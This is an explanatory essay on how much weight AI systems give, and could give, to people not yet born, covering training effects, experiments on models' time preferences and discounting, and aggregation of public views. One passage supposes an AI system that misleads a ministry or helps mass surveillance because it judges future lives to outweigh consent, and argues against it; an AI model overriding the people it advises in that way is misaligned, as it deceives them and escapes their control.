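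People who favour their own families can justify spending less on protecting strangers in 2200 from a flood that nobody caused, just as they can justify spending less on living strangers. Favouring their families doesn't justify causing the flood, though. Lloyd mentions a plan to relieve hunger today by increasing greenhouse gas emissions, and thinks that people who discount for time will view it more favourably. But both the hungry and the later victims are usually strangers to a citizen of a rich country, so she can't defend the plan by appealing to her ties. She would have to argue that the hungry need help more, or that the later harm is smaller or less certain. A government that would not let a power station poison a thousand living foreigners to make electricity cheaper at home has no better excuse if the poison takes 200 years to leak out.

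## What AI systems take from human judgments about future people

A government might ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, whether to build a power station that will provide cheaper electricity but kill people by leaking poison in 200 years. The answer will depend partly on how the developer trained the model. Developers train a model on human text, then on ratings of its answers, and often on written principles, none of which come from people who will be born in 2200.

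### How training passes on a leaning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in billions of documents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this training teaches it values along with facts. Given the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because people very rarely write the opposite. "A life in 2200 matters" has no such standard ending, so the model has to draw on climate reports, science fiction, and philosophy and economics textbooks, which disagree.

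People who are not yet born have written none of the text that AI models learn from, though some of it is about them. This doesn't tell us whether a model will show more or less concern for them than the public does. Philosophers who write about distance in time mostly reject discounting, and most other people never write about it, so the text may well express more concern for later generations than the public feels. But some text shows no concern for later generations because it leaves them out, as when a plan for a new road counts costs and benefits for only thirty years.

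Models can pick up attitudes that nobody in the text states. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories about people who help others with spreadsheets or comfort them. The helpers never said which task they preferred, but their body language suggested it. Before this training, the model chose a spreadsheet task over a comforting one 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on stories where the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and fell to 16% where they seemed to dislike them. Ordinary training text is much less concentrated than a few thousand stories on one theme, so a document such as a road plan would have a far weaker effect. Still, a model could pick up human indifference to the future from text in which nobody defends it.

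Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. In the usual method, each answer gets a score r, and the predicted share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A recommends spending money on malaria nets now, answer B recommends preventing pandemics in the next century, and 70% of raters prefer A. The answers' scores then differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If the model used to give both answers equally often, its odds of giving A become e^(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.25, the odds are about 30 to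 1, so the model gives A about 97% of the time and gives B, which 30% of raters prefer, only about 3% of the time.

Human raters mostly compare AI answers to everyday requests and seldom see questions about the next century. They can judge at once whether an answer helps the person asking, but not how it will affect anyone in 2200. Their ratings therefore favour the user, even if the raters care a great deal about later generations. Some developers have another model do the rating, but that model also learned from human text and usually from human ratings.

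This later training can shift the attitudes a model expresses away from those in the text it learned from. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The version trained only on text scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the other. The version that Meta had trained further, partly on human preferences, scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". Meta combined several training methods, so we can't attribute the drop to human ratings alone, and the questionnaire doesn't ask about future people.

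Written principles let a developer state directly that the interests of unborn people count. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then rates answers by the same list. Living people still write the principles, though, and the model interprets them using what it has already learned. For example, the principle "avoid harming others" doesn't specify whether "others" includes someone born in 2200.

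Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, similarly object that the common aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest leaves open what counts as help or harm. They propose five values they consider more basic. One is "sustainable intergenerational existence," which requires people to have children and protect the environment so that later generations can live. They also argue that the published principles of Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce implicitly support all five.

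Implicit support does little to help a model that has to advise on a power station. Even Hou and Green's explicit value would not settle the matter. It protects the existence of later generations, but humanity could survive for thousands of years after the leak, and the value doesn't determine how much any one future person counts. Hou and Green accept that developers would have to turn their values into more specific principles before using them in training.

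### Gabriel's question

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the right goals or values, so whose values those are matters. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could follow. They have different consequences for someone born in 2200.

| What the system follows | When it protects someone born in 2200 |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | If the user tells it to |
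| The user's intentions | If the user means it to |
| The preferences that the user's behaviour reveals | As far as her choices show concern for that person |
| The preferences she would have if informed and rational | As far as she would then care |
| People's interests | If the interests of unborn people count |
| Moral values | If those values include duties to unborn people |

In the first four rows, the unborn person depends entirely on the user. Better information might correct a user's belief that technology will save the later victims, but it needn't make her care about them. Gabriel asks whether only the interests of people now alive should count, or also those of people "not yet born".

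A system that serves only living people may still protect future people, because living people care about them or have a stake in their welfare. But Gabriel expects this protection to weaken the further in the future people live. Suppose two tanks of nuclear waste will each kill 1,000 people, one in 50 years and the other in 500. If the system counts the victims only as much as living people care about them, it will spend more on the first tank, although the second will do just as much harm. Gabriel therefore thinks concern for future people is better based on the idea that they have value themselves.

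The surveys of human concern support his expectation, but they also show how arbitrary the resulting protection could be. Depending on the survey, people's answers imply that a life in 100 years is worth anywhere from about 2% to 86% as much as a life now. A developer who wanted a system to reflect public concern would have to choose between these figures on some other basis.

Gabriel also makes the more general point that a model trained on people's behaviour learns what they do, which may be wrong. If most people neglect later generations, a model that copies them perfectly will neglect later generations too.

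### Whose views count, and how to combine them

One proposal is that an AI system should act on society's combined views instead of those of its user or developer. Baum (2020) argues in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* that this idea has a weak basis, because society has no single combined view. Designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them into one (aggregation).

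Each decision can exclude unborn people or reduce their influence. If only living people have standing, unborn people count only through others' concern. If unborn people have standing too, designers still cannot ask for their views. Designers could predict those views or appoint someone to speak for unborn people, as in the Japanese experiments with representatives of later groups, but both methods rely on guesses by the living. Some guesses are easy, such as that people in 2200 will presumably not want to be poisoned, but it is much harder to guess how they would want a government to balance their wealth against present poverty.

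The way an AI system combines people's judgments matters even when it only includes people alive today. Suppose two of ten people give someone born in 2200 the same weight as a living person, and the other eight give her a tenth of that weight. The average weight is 0.28, but the median is 0.1. A system that uses the average will therefore give her almost three times as much weight as one that uses the median, even though both start from the same judgments.

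In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) propose replacing a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly, which they simulate by having a model play American citizens with profiles drawn from 2023 census data. The method gives standing to people who were living in the United States in 2023, measures their views by having a model guess how each would vote, and aggregates the votes into a share for each option. It may be a good way to reduce political bias, and they found that it did, but the assembly has no members from future generations.

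Giving unborn people standing would create a further problem, because decisions now affect who will be born. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could manipulate the values an AI system learns from by changing society, through fertility policy or even genocide. If a system gave future citizens votes in advance, a government could gain influence over it by encouraging its supporters to have more children.

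In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) conclude that combining people's views can't replace moral judgment and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. This seems right for unborn people, since a developer who decides to ask the public has already chosen to leave out people who will live in 2200.

### Choosing between present and future charities

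*Story Imprinting* also measured models' attitudes to future generations. The researchers put 16 questions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, such as whether future people matter as much as people alive now, and collected 100 answers to each. Another copy of GPT-4.1 then classified every answer as future-focused, present-focused, mixed, unclear or a refusal. It classified 25.2% as future-focused, and many of the others as mixed rather than present-focused.

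GPT-4.1 also had to choose between the fictional charities in each of 24 pairs. In one pair, one charity would watch for new pathogens that might cause outbreaks in the coming decades, and the other would distribute malaria nets. The model's average probability of choosing the future-focused charity was 16.3%.

This result is better evidence of a preference for proven benefits than of indifference to unborn people, because the descriptions of the two charities differ in more than time. According to independent evaluations, the malaria charity saves a child for several thousand dollars, whereas the pathogen charity is effective only if dangerous pathogens emerge. Someone who cared equally about every generation could choose the malaria charity's nets because they are more certain to work. Many of the people who would benefit from pathogen surveillance are also already alive.

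The researchers then trained copies of the model on 6,000 stories in which a character defends either the future or the present, with half the stories on each side. Small details, such as a sweatshirt or a mug, linked each character to an elite university like Yale or a less prestigious one like Wichita State. In one set, the elite characters defended the future. In another they defended the present, and in a third the researchers assigned universities at random. The sets were otherwise identical. The table shows the percentage of future-focused answers and choices for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

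| Stories used in training | GPT-4.1, answers | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, answers | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 16.3 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| Universities at random | 27.5 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Elite characters defend the future | 54.8 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Elite characters defend the present | 21.1 | 44.8 | 61.8 | 68.5 |

Changing only the names of universities raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers that favoured the future from 27.5% to 54.8%. The name of a university is no reason to care more or less about people in 2200. Arguments in ordinary training text also come with signs of their writers' status, so a model's leaning may partly reflect who has defended each side.

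Even more surprisingly, the second row shows that stories giving both sides equal space more than quadrupled GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the future-focused charity, while the share of its answers that favoured the future rose by only about two percentage points. The model also almost always took a side, whereas before it had often given a mixed view. The researchers found in other experiments that training on neutral stories can also shift a model's preferences, so the arguments may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the original 16.3% was not a firmly fixed attitude. A developer who checks only how often a model's answers favour future generations could miss a large change in what it recommends.

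### Delayed money and exchange rates between lives

Researchers have more often tested how models discount delayed money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test with a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate k for the same hyperbola used for social distance, with days of delay replacing N. For versions of Claude and Gemini, k was 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for human controls. At those rates, $100 in a year is equivalent to about $63 now for the models and $17 for the humans.

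The models were much more patient than people, but being patient about money is not the same as caring about future people. If we applied the models' k to lives, the denominator after 100 years would be about 59, so one life now would count as much as 59 lives then. That is a steeper discount than the median respondent's 45 to one in Cropper and colleagues' survey. The calculation mainly shows that a rate from choices over a few months can't replace a judgment about the next century.

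Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed a hyperbola closely, and larger models generally fitted one better. They infer that these models give considerable weight to future value. But a good fit to a hyperbola doesn't establish this, because a hyperbola can fall steeply. One that halves the value after a month leaves less than 2% of it after five years, while an exponential curve that falls by 1% a month leaves 55%.

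They also estimated how GPT-4o trades lives in different countries. The model made many choices between pairs of outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of saving N people from population X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Two quantities are equivalent when their values on the two curves are equal. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked outright, it may deny preferring either country's people. A model could similarly say that people count equally whenever they live, yet make choices that favor some generations over others.

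The ten-to-one ratio needs care, however, because it depends on a logarithmic curve, on which going from 1 life to 10 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. If the same curve applied to future people, saving a quadrillion of them instead of one would add only 15 times as much value as saving ten instead of one. Few people would accept that on reflection. Mazeika and colleagues also compared populations by country and religion, not by when people live, so the finding suggests how one could test for a bias against the unborn but does not show that there is one.

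### Whether models' answers are stable

GPT-4o's preferences changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or rephrased the request. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that eight models gave similar answers when they repeated a questionnaire. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant barely changed its beliefs about whether the world is good or safe, but it changed answers to a broader survey about morality, authority and nature.

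Other tests found less stability. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models rank 140 moral statements and report that the wording of the request made a notable difference. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the expected pattern of waiting for delayed money more often when the extra reward is larger and the delay shorter. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reports significant limitations in surveys that try to measure which culture's values a model shares, and calls for systematic checks of whether the results come from the model or from the test design.

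These findings are compatible because a model can give the same answer to several versions of one question and a different answer to another question about the same issue. Frederick found that people do this when they compare present and future lives. GPT-4.1 did it after training on the balanced stories, so rewording the charity question would not have revealed the problem.

A more direct test would ask models to choose between saving 100 people now and saving a larger number in 25 or 100 years, with the same chance of success, and then ask separately how bad each death would be. It should also distinguish a model's own leaning from what it does on a user's behalf. *EconEvals* (2025) does this for money by first having a model choose between $100 now and a later sum for a user, without guidance, and then telling it which interest rate the user wants applied. A similar test with lives could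 show whether a model that favours the living by default would stop doing so for a ministry that had decided to count everyone equally.

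## How much weight an AI system should give to people not yet born

A ministry can afford only one of two pollution programmes that cost the same, and it asks an AI system to choose. One would save 100 people this year and the other would save 300 people in 100 years. *Discounting human lives*, in Resources, describes a similar question that Cropper and colleagues put to Maryland households in 1990.

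If the system lowers the value of a life at a yearly rate d, the number of present lives that the 300 later ones count for is

300 / (1 + d)^100

| How the system weighs the later group | Present lives the 300 count for | Whom it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 300 | The 300 |
| Discount of 1% a year | 111 | The 300 |
| Discount of 2% a year | 41 | The 100 |
| Equal weight, but a 30% chance of success | 90 | The 100 |
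| Social bias, with both groups equally unknown | 300 | The 300 |

Saving 100 people now and saving 300 people in 100 years have equal value at an annual discount rate of about 1.1%, which makes a life in 100 years count for a third of a life now. Even without discounting, someone who counts everyone equally should save the 100 if the later programme has less than a one-in-three chance of working. A 1% discount rate and a 90% chance of success are together enough to favour the 100, because they reduce the value of the 300 to just under 100 present lives.

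Social bias makes no difference if the officials feel equally distant from both groups. Economic growth doesn't matter much here either, because the programmes save lives rather than money, and being richer doesn't make a person's death less bad.

A developer could give future people the same weight the public does, count equal interests equally, or vary the weight with the system's role. The developer could also avoid choosing a single weight by setting limits on harm or by dividing the weight between moral views.

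### Copying the public's weights

The best argument for copying the public's level of concern for future people is democratic. In 1962 the economist Stephen Marglin described the alternative as "an authoritarian rejection of individual preferences". Parfit calls this the Argument from Democracy, on which the US government should care less about the further future if most living Americans do. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* connects it to the ideal that governments should base policy on their citizens' preferences.

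This argument applies especially strongly to AI developers. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, quotes Nordhaus's complaint that Stern's review took "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". Stern was at least reporting to an elected government, whereas a company that builds one discount rate into a system for users in many countries is not accountable to voters in any of them.

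In 1982 the political theorist Robert Goodin took the opposite view, that public policy had no more reason to reflect people's time preferences than their trouble with large numbers or difficult arithmetic. A defender of Marglin can reply that preferences, unlike arithmetic, have no right answers, so nobody is mistaken in preferring whisky to wine. But that preference mainly affects the drinker, whereas acting on a preference for saving the 100 means that 300 other people die. Gabriel notes that preferences about how other people behave can restrict those people's freedom or happiness, and thinks such preferences shouldn't count automatically. The same seems true of preferences about whom to save, especially when one of the groups has no vote.

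The democratic argument also concerns only who should decide. Voters may be entitled to choose the 100, and the ministry may have to obey them. But if a voter asks an AI system which programme is better, telling them which one most people prefer doesn't answer the question.

Economists who want to follow people's actual preferences usually infer them from interest rates. The Cato Institute article objects that interest rates show how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, and that they mostly reflect the choices of people rich enough to save. The same interest rates can also lead to different discount rates, as when the Biden administration derived 2% from US Treasury yields and Nordhaus derived 4.5%.

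A better argument for market rates doesn't involve giving anyone less weight. Suppose climate change will do $100 trillion of damage in 100 years and preventing it would cost $10 trillion now. A government could invest the $10 trillion instead. At 3% a year it would grow to over $190 trillion, more than enough to cover the damage, but at 2% it would reach only about $70 trillion. The ministry could likewise invest its budget and perhaps save more than 300 people later. But every government for a century would have to leave the money alone, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has pointed out that no safe investments last as long as the effects of climate change.

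The ratings that developers use to train AI systems have a weakness similar to that of interest rates. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that they measure users' immediate satisfaction, which may not match what benefits users or society over time.

Elections express the public's views directly but imprecisely. The US government valued the harm done by each ton of carbon dioxide at $42 under Barack Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden, partly because officials changed the rate at which they discounted future harm. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop considering the figure. An AI system that copied official policy would have changed how much weight it gave to harm to the same future people three times in about a decade.

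### Adding people's love for their descendants

*The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden, 2024) finds that counting people's love for their children makes almost no difference to the weight given to later generations once future people themselves count. An AI system that already counts future people would therefore change little by also counting that love, even though people who discount the future still feel it.

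A planner who counts parents' concern for their children may favour the future only because the planner has left out the grandparents' concern for the parents. Suppose two generations are the same size, and parents care half as much about their children's welfare as about their own. If the planner counts both generations equally and adds the parents' concern, a unit of welfare for the parents counts for 1 and a unit for the children counts for 1.5. But the grandparents cared about the parents in the same way. When the planner includes their concern, a unit for the parents also counts for 1.5, and the two generations are equal again.

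Eden shows that the same thing happens over any number of generations if the population grows at a constant rate and the planner doesn't discount too steeply. Real population growth varies, so Eden also calculated the effect using estimates of past and future growth. For a planner who doesn't discount later generations, leaving out people's love for their descendants makes the yearly rate wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points over the next 1,000 years. Correcting that error would raise the ministry's 300 later lives to about 303. For a planner who discounts later generations by 10% a year, the error is at most 0.15 percentage points.

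The calculation includes the wishes of people who have died. Eden defends this by arguing that a father can take comfort in believing that his children will live well after his death. He has more reason to believe it if governments routinely honour the wishes of the dead. If the planner ignores those wishes, love for descendants matters more over short periods but still favours the future. With no other discounting, it would raise the 300 to about 322.

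One limit of the result is that, with very steep discounting, love for descendants can determine the long-run rate by itself. The result also doesn't settle how to compare policies that lead to different numbers of people. Above all, Eden assumes that future people count in their own right. Someone who thinks they count only because living people care about them will reject that assumption, so the result doesn't refute Marglin. But it means a developer who already counts future people in their own right needn't also measure how much people love their grandchildren.

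### Which survey to copy

A developer who accepts the democratic argument still has to decide which of the public's answers to copy. The table applies the survey results to the ministry's choice.

| Source of the weight | Present lives the 300 count for | Whom the system saves |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer in the surveys by Cropper and colleagues | 7 | The 100 |
| Law and colleagues, one life now against ten later | 29 | The 100 |
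| Law and colleagues, one life against one, varying the present life's chance | 219 | The 300 |
| Law and colleagues, one life against one, varying the future life's chance | 258 | The 300 |
| Frederick, the majority's answer on how bad each death would be | 300 | The 300 |

The choice depends on whether a life in 100 years counts for more or less than a third of a life now, and some surveys put the value above a third while others put it below. One way to choose between the surveys is to use the one whose question most resembles the decision.

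By that test, Cropper and colleagues' question looks best, because it also involves two pollution programmes. But many of their respondents chose to save people now because they expected technology to save the later victims. If the ministry's estimate of 300 already allows for better technology, a system that applied the ratio of 45 to one would count that technology twice.

The respondents also gave less weight to saving older people than to saving younger ones. A developer who copies the public's preference about time because the public holds it has no obvious reason to leave out the public's preference about age.

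### Counting equal interests equally

An AI system doesn't need survey evidence to justify counting equal interests equally. The best argument for doing so is the argument against pure time preference, which is that a person's date of birth doesn't make their suffering or death matter less. The Cato Institute article suggests a compromise between zero and high rates such as 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the welfare of a person living 300 years from now counts for about 1% as much as ours, and at 0.5% it counts for only about a fifth as much. Being in the middle doesn't justify a rate, so someone who chooses 0.5% still has to explain why a person born later should count for less at all.

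The main worry is the number of future people. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) gives a conservative estimate of 100 trillion and describes a choice between saving a hundred people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves 1,000 people on average, so a system that picks the option with the highest average number of lives saved should take it, even though the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

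This is a serious objection to relying on average outcomes when the chances are tiny, but not to giving future people equal weight. The same gamble would be just as troubling if all the people it might save were alive today. A system could ignore chances that nobody can measure, no matter when the people affected live, and still count the ministry's 300 in full.

Many of the people in such estimates will also exist only if humanity survives. As Barrett and Schmidt note, some philosophers think it is neither good nor bad to bring new people into existence. These philosophers could give equal weight to everyone who will exist without thinking that a quadrillion people who never exist have lost anything. The 300 are different because the ministry assumes they will be alive and in danger whichever programme it picks.

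Large numbers can still matter when the chances are not tiny. If a nuclear waste site will kill one person a year for 10,000 years, giving future people equal weight implies spending as much to prevent those deaths as to save 10,000 people now. That seems reasonable if the estimate is reliable.

A related worry is that people alive now would have to give up almost everything. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that Stern's near-zero time preference, combined with a value of 1 for η, implies saving 97.5% of economic output. Critics replied that the calculation leaves out technological progress. Dasgupta accepted the near-zero rate but argued for raising η to 2 or 3. If later people are richer, a higher η gives people today less reason to sacrifice for them, without treating anyone's welfare as less important.

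### Whether a system would override the living

Barrett and Schmidt also discuss an argument that considerations such as fairness and consent give way when enough is at stake. Most people accept this in a war or a natural disaster. But if trillions of future lives are always at stake, it seems they should always give way. An AI system that reasoned like this might mislead the ministry into choosing the later programme, or help a government watch everyone's movements in case someone builds a devastating weapon at home.

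Barrett and Schmidt reply that few theorists think a state can acquire the right to rule simply by doing enough good, and that a government which declares a permanent emergency may abuse its power. They add that free societies are less likely to entrench mistaken values for centuries, so future people also have an interest in freedom. This is a good reason for caution, but it depends on a prediction, and a system convinced that it knew better might predict that overriding people would turn out well in this case.

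It is safer to separate how much weight a system gives to people from how much authority it has. A civil servant who believes a minister's decision will lead to 200 deaths should tell him so, but she may not forge his signature. An AI adviser could likewise count the 300 people equally, recommend saving them and then accept the ministry's decision. The system has to respect the limit on its authority even when it believes breaking that limit would save more people.

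Future people have not chosen an AI system as their representative and can't correct it if it misjudges what they want. This weakens any claim the system might make to speak for them, even though they outnumber today's voters and have no vote.

### Different weights for different roles

We usually expect officials to be more impartial than private citizens. Barrett and Schmidt cite Goodin's argument that individuals may reasonably favour their family and friends, but that legislators should set such ties aside when they make laws. Gabriel thinks people would probably choose different principles for an AI personal assistant than for an AI system with a public function, such as in healthcare or welfare.

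On this view, an assistant may help the woman with $1,000 pay for her brother's medical treatment without first weighing his needs against those of people in 2200. It would be acting on her family ties, since it has none of its own. But it shouldn't help her save money by burying waste that will poison someone in a century. An adviser to the ministry can't appeal to family ties, or to discounting for kinship, when it compares the 100 with the 300, because both groups are strangers.

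One might object that the ministry has ties to the 100 as citizens, since they obey its laws and pay for the programme. Some theorists hold that certain duties of justice apply only between people who cooperate or live under the same coercive institutions. Barrett and Schmidt expect such relations to be weaker across generations. But these theories are mainly about how equally to distribute wealth and opportunities. Someone can believe a state owes its own citizens a fairer share of income than it owes others without believing it may save 100 of them and let 300 later people die.

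The 300 people may also be citizens of the same state. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments don't rule over future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. That may be true of laws, but future people can't undo a century of pollution by repealing a law.

The role-based answer is harder to defend if nearly everyone has an assistant. One assistant that favours its user does little harm to later generations. But future people already have no voice in politics or markets, and they would be at a further disadvantage if most living people had a skilled advocate and they had none. Lawyers favour their clients too, but in court the other side usually has a lawyer and the judge is impartial. Partial assistants are therefore easier to defend if public bodies have impartial advisers and every assistant refuses to help with serious harm to outsiders.

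Roles can also overlap. If an official asks her ordinary assistant to draft the recommendation on pollution, it should weigh people as a public adviser would, because the decision affects the public, even if it uses her preferences to plan her holiday. Some evidence suggests that this separation could be difficult. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, two versions of the language model Qwen3 discounted delayed money about 1.6 times as steeply when researchers had them answer as a heroin user. A system that adopts its user's point of view may also adopt the user's impatience, though the experiment didn't test choices about other people's lives.

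If the law requires the ministry to discount lives by 2% a year, an adviser can apply that rate and explain how it affects the comparison. It could report that the later programme counts for 41 present lives at the official rate, but would be better at any rate below 1.1%. The officials would then know that choosing the 100 means accepting a rate of at least 1.1%. The adviser would still need a default for ministries that don't specify a rate. If Goodin is right that public decisions should be impartial, the default should be to give present and future lives equal weight.

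### Limits on harm

Many decisions don't require an exact weight for future people. Gabriel describes rights as claims that limit what others may do to someone, even for a greater total benefit. An AI system could refuse to help build a power station that will poison people in 200 years without first calculating how to weigh that harm against the benefit of cheaper electricity.

The best argument for such limits is that people who disagree about discounting may still accept them. Gabriel reports wide agreement across cultures that individuals deserve some protection from violence, but less agreement on whether they are entitled to particular goods and services. According to Barrett and Schmidt, many political philosophers think we owe it to future people not to bring them into lives that fall below a minimum standard or in which their rights are violated. These duties can also remain manageable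 no matter how many people there will be. For example, someone can avoid poisoning a quadrillion people by not releasing the poison, but could not give each of them a dollar.

However, limits on harm can't settle the ministry's choice, because both programmes rescue people. Such limits also don't remove the need to consider numbers. Suppose a factory will give each of 10 billion later people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, killing about ten people in all. A system that forbids every such risk would have to forbid most industry, but one that ignores each risk because it is tiny would allow about ten deaths.

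A partial solution is to judge risks to future people by the same standard as risks to people now. This rule prevents the ministry from accepting more risk merely because the victims live later, though it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

Gabriel warns that it may also be technically hard to guarantee respect for rights in systems that learn mainly by maximising a score. A developer would have to check that the system respects rights even when violating them would earn it a higher score, not just that it can describe them correctly.

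### Dividing weight between moral views

A developer who isn't sure which moral view is right could give some weight to each. Gabriel mentions the parliamentary model, in which a person estimates the probability that each moral theory is true and uses those probabilities to judge the options.

For example, suppose a system gives a 30% probability to equal weight and 70% to a discount of 2% a year. On average, the 300 then count for

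0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 41 ≈ 119

present lives, so the system saves them. It would do so whenever equal weight had a probability above about 23%. But if the moral views voted in proportion to their probabilities, the 100 would win by 70% to 30%. The developer therefore has to choose a method of combining the views as well as a probability for each.

Averaging moral views by their probability gives the most influence to the view on which the most is at stake. If one view counts 100 trillion possible people equally, even a 1% probability for that view could determine almost every decision. Dividing the budget between the views would prevent this. If the full budget could save either 100 people now or 300 later, and each programme's results scale with its funding, spending 70% on the present programme and 30% on the later one would save 70 people now and 90 later. Neither view's recommendation would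 be followed in full.

Gabriel objects that people also disagree about the probabilities. Someone who is certain that everyone counts equally has no reason to accept 30%. People may still accept dividing the budget as a political compromise, but the division then depends on their agreement rather than on the developer's estimate of the truth.

Another approach is to have people take account of one another's preferences. Millner (2016), in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, models people who disagree about how much later generations matter, but who judge other people's wellbeing by those people's own preferences. In the simplest version, each person cares directly about the next generation, which in turn cares about the one after it. The weight that someone gives to the nth generation from now is

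f × m^(n−1)

where f is the weight she gives to the next generation's wellbeing and m is the average of f across the population. For her own descendants' generation she uses her own weight, but after that she accepts the average weight of the people who will be alive.

Suppose that f is 0.9 for Ines and 0.5 for Paul, and that half the population has Ines's value and half has Paul's, so the average, m, is 0.7. If a generation lasts 25 years, the 300 people belong to the fourth generation from now.

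| | Present lives the 300 count for, if everyone were like this person | Present lives the 300 count for, respecting others' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 197 | 93 |
| Paul | 19 | 51 |

Ines and Paul now agree that the weight should fall by 30% with each generation after the next. Millner shows that such agreement on the long-run rate holds more generally, however much people disagree at the start. But Ines still gives each later generation 1.8 times as much weight as Paul does, even though they agree on the rate.

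Respecting other people's preferences also changes Ines's choice from saving the 300 to saving the 100. This is hard to accept if she thinks Paul is wrong to care so little about later generations. The 300 people lose just as much by dying whether or not the previous generation cared about them. If an AI system adopted Millner's kind of respect, each generation's lack of concern for the next would reduce the weight it gave to everyone who came after.
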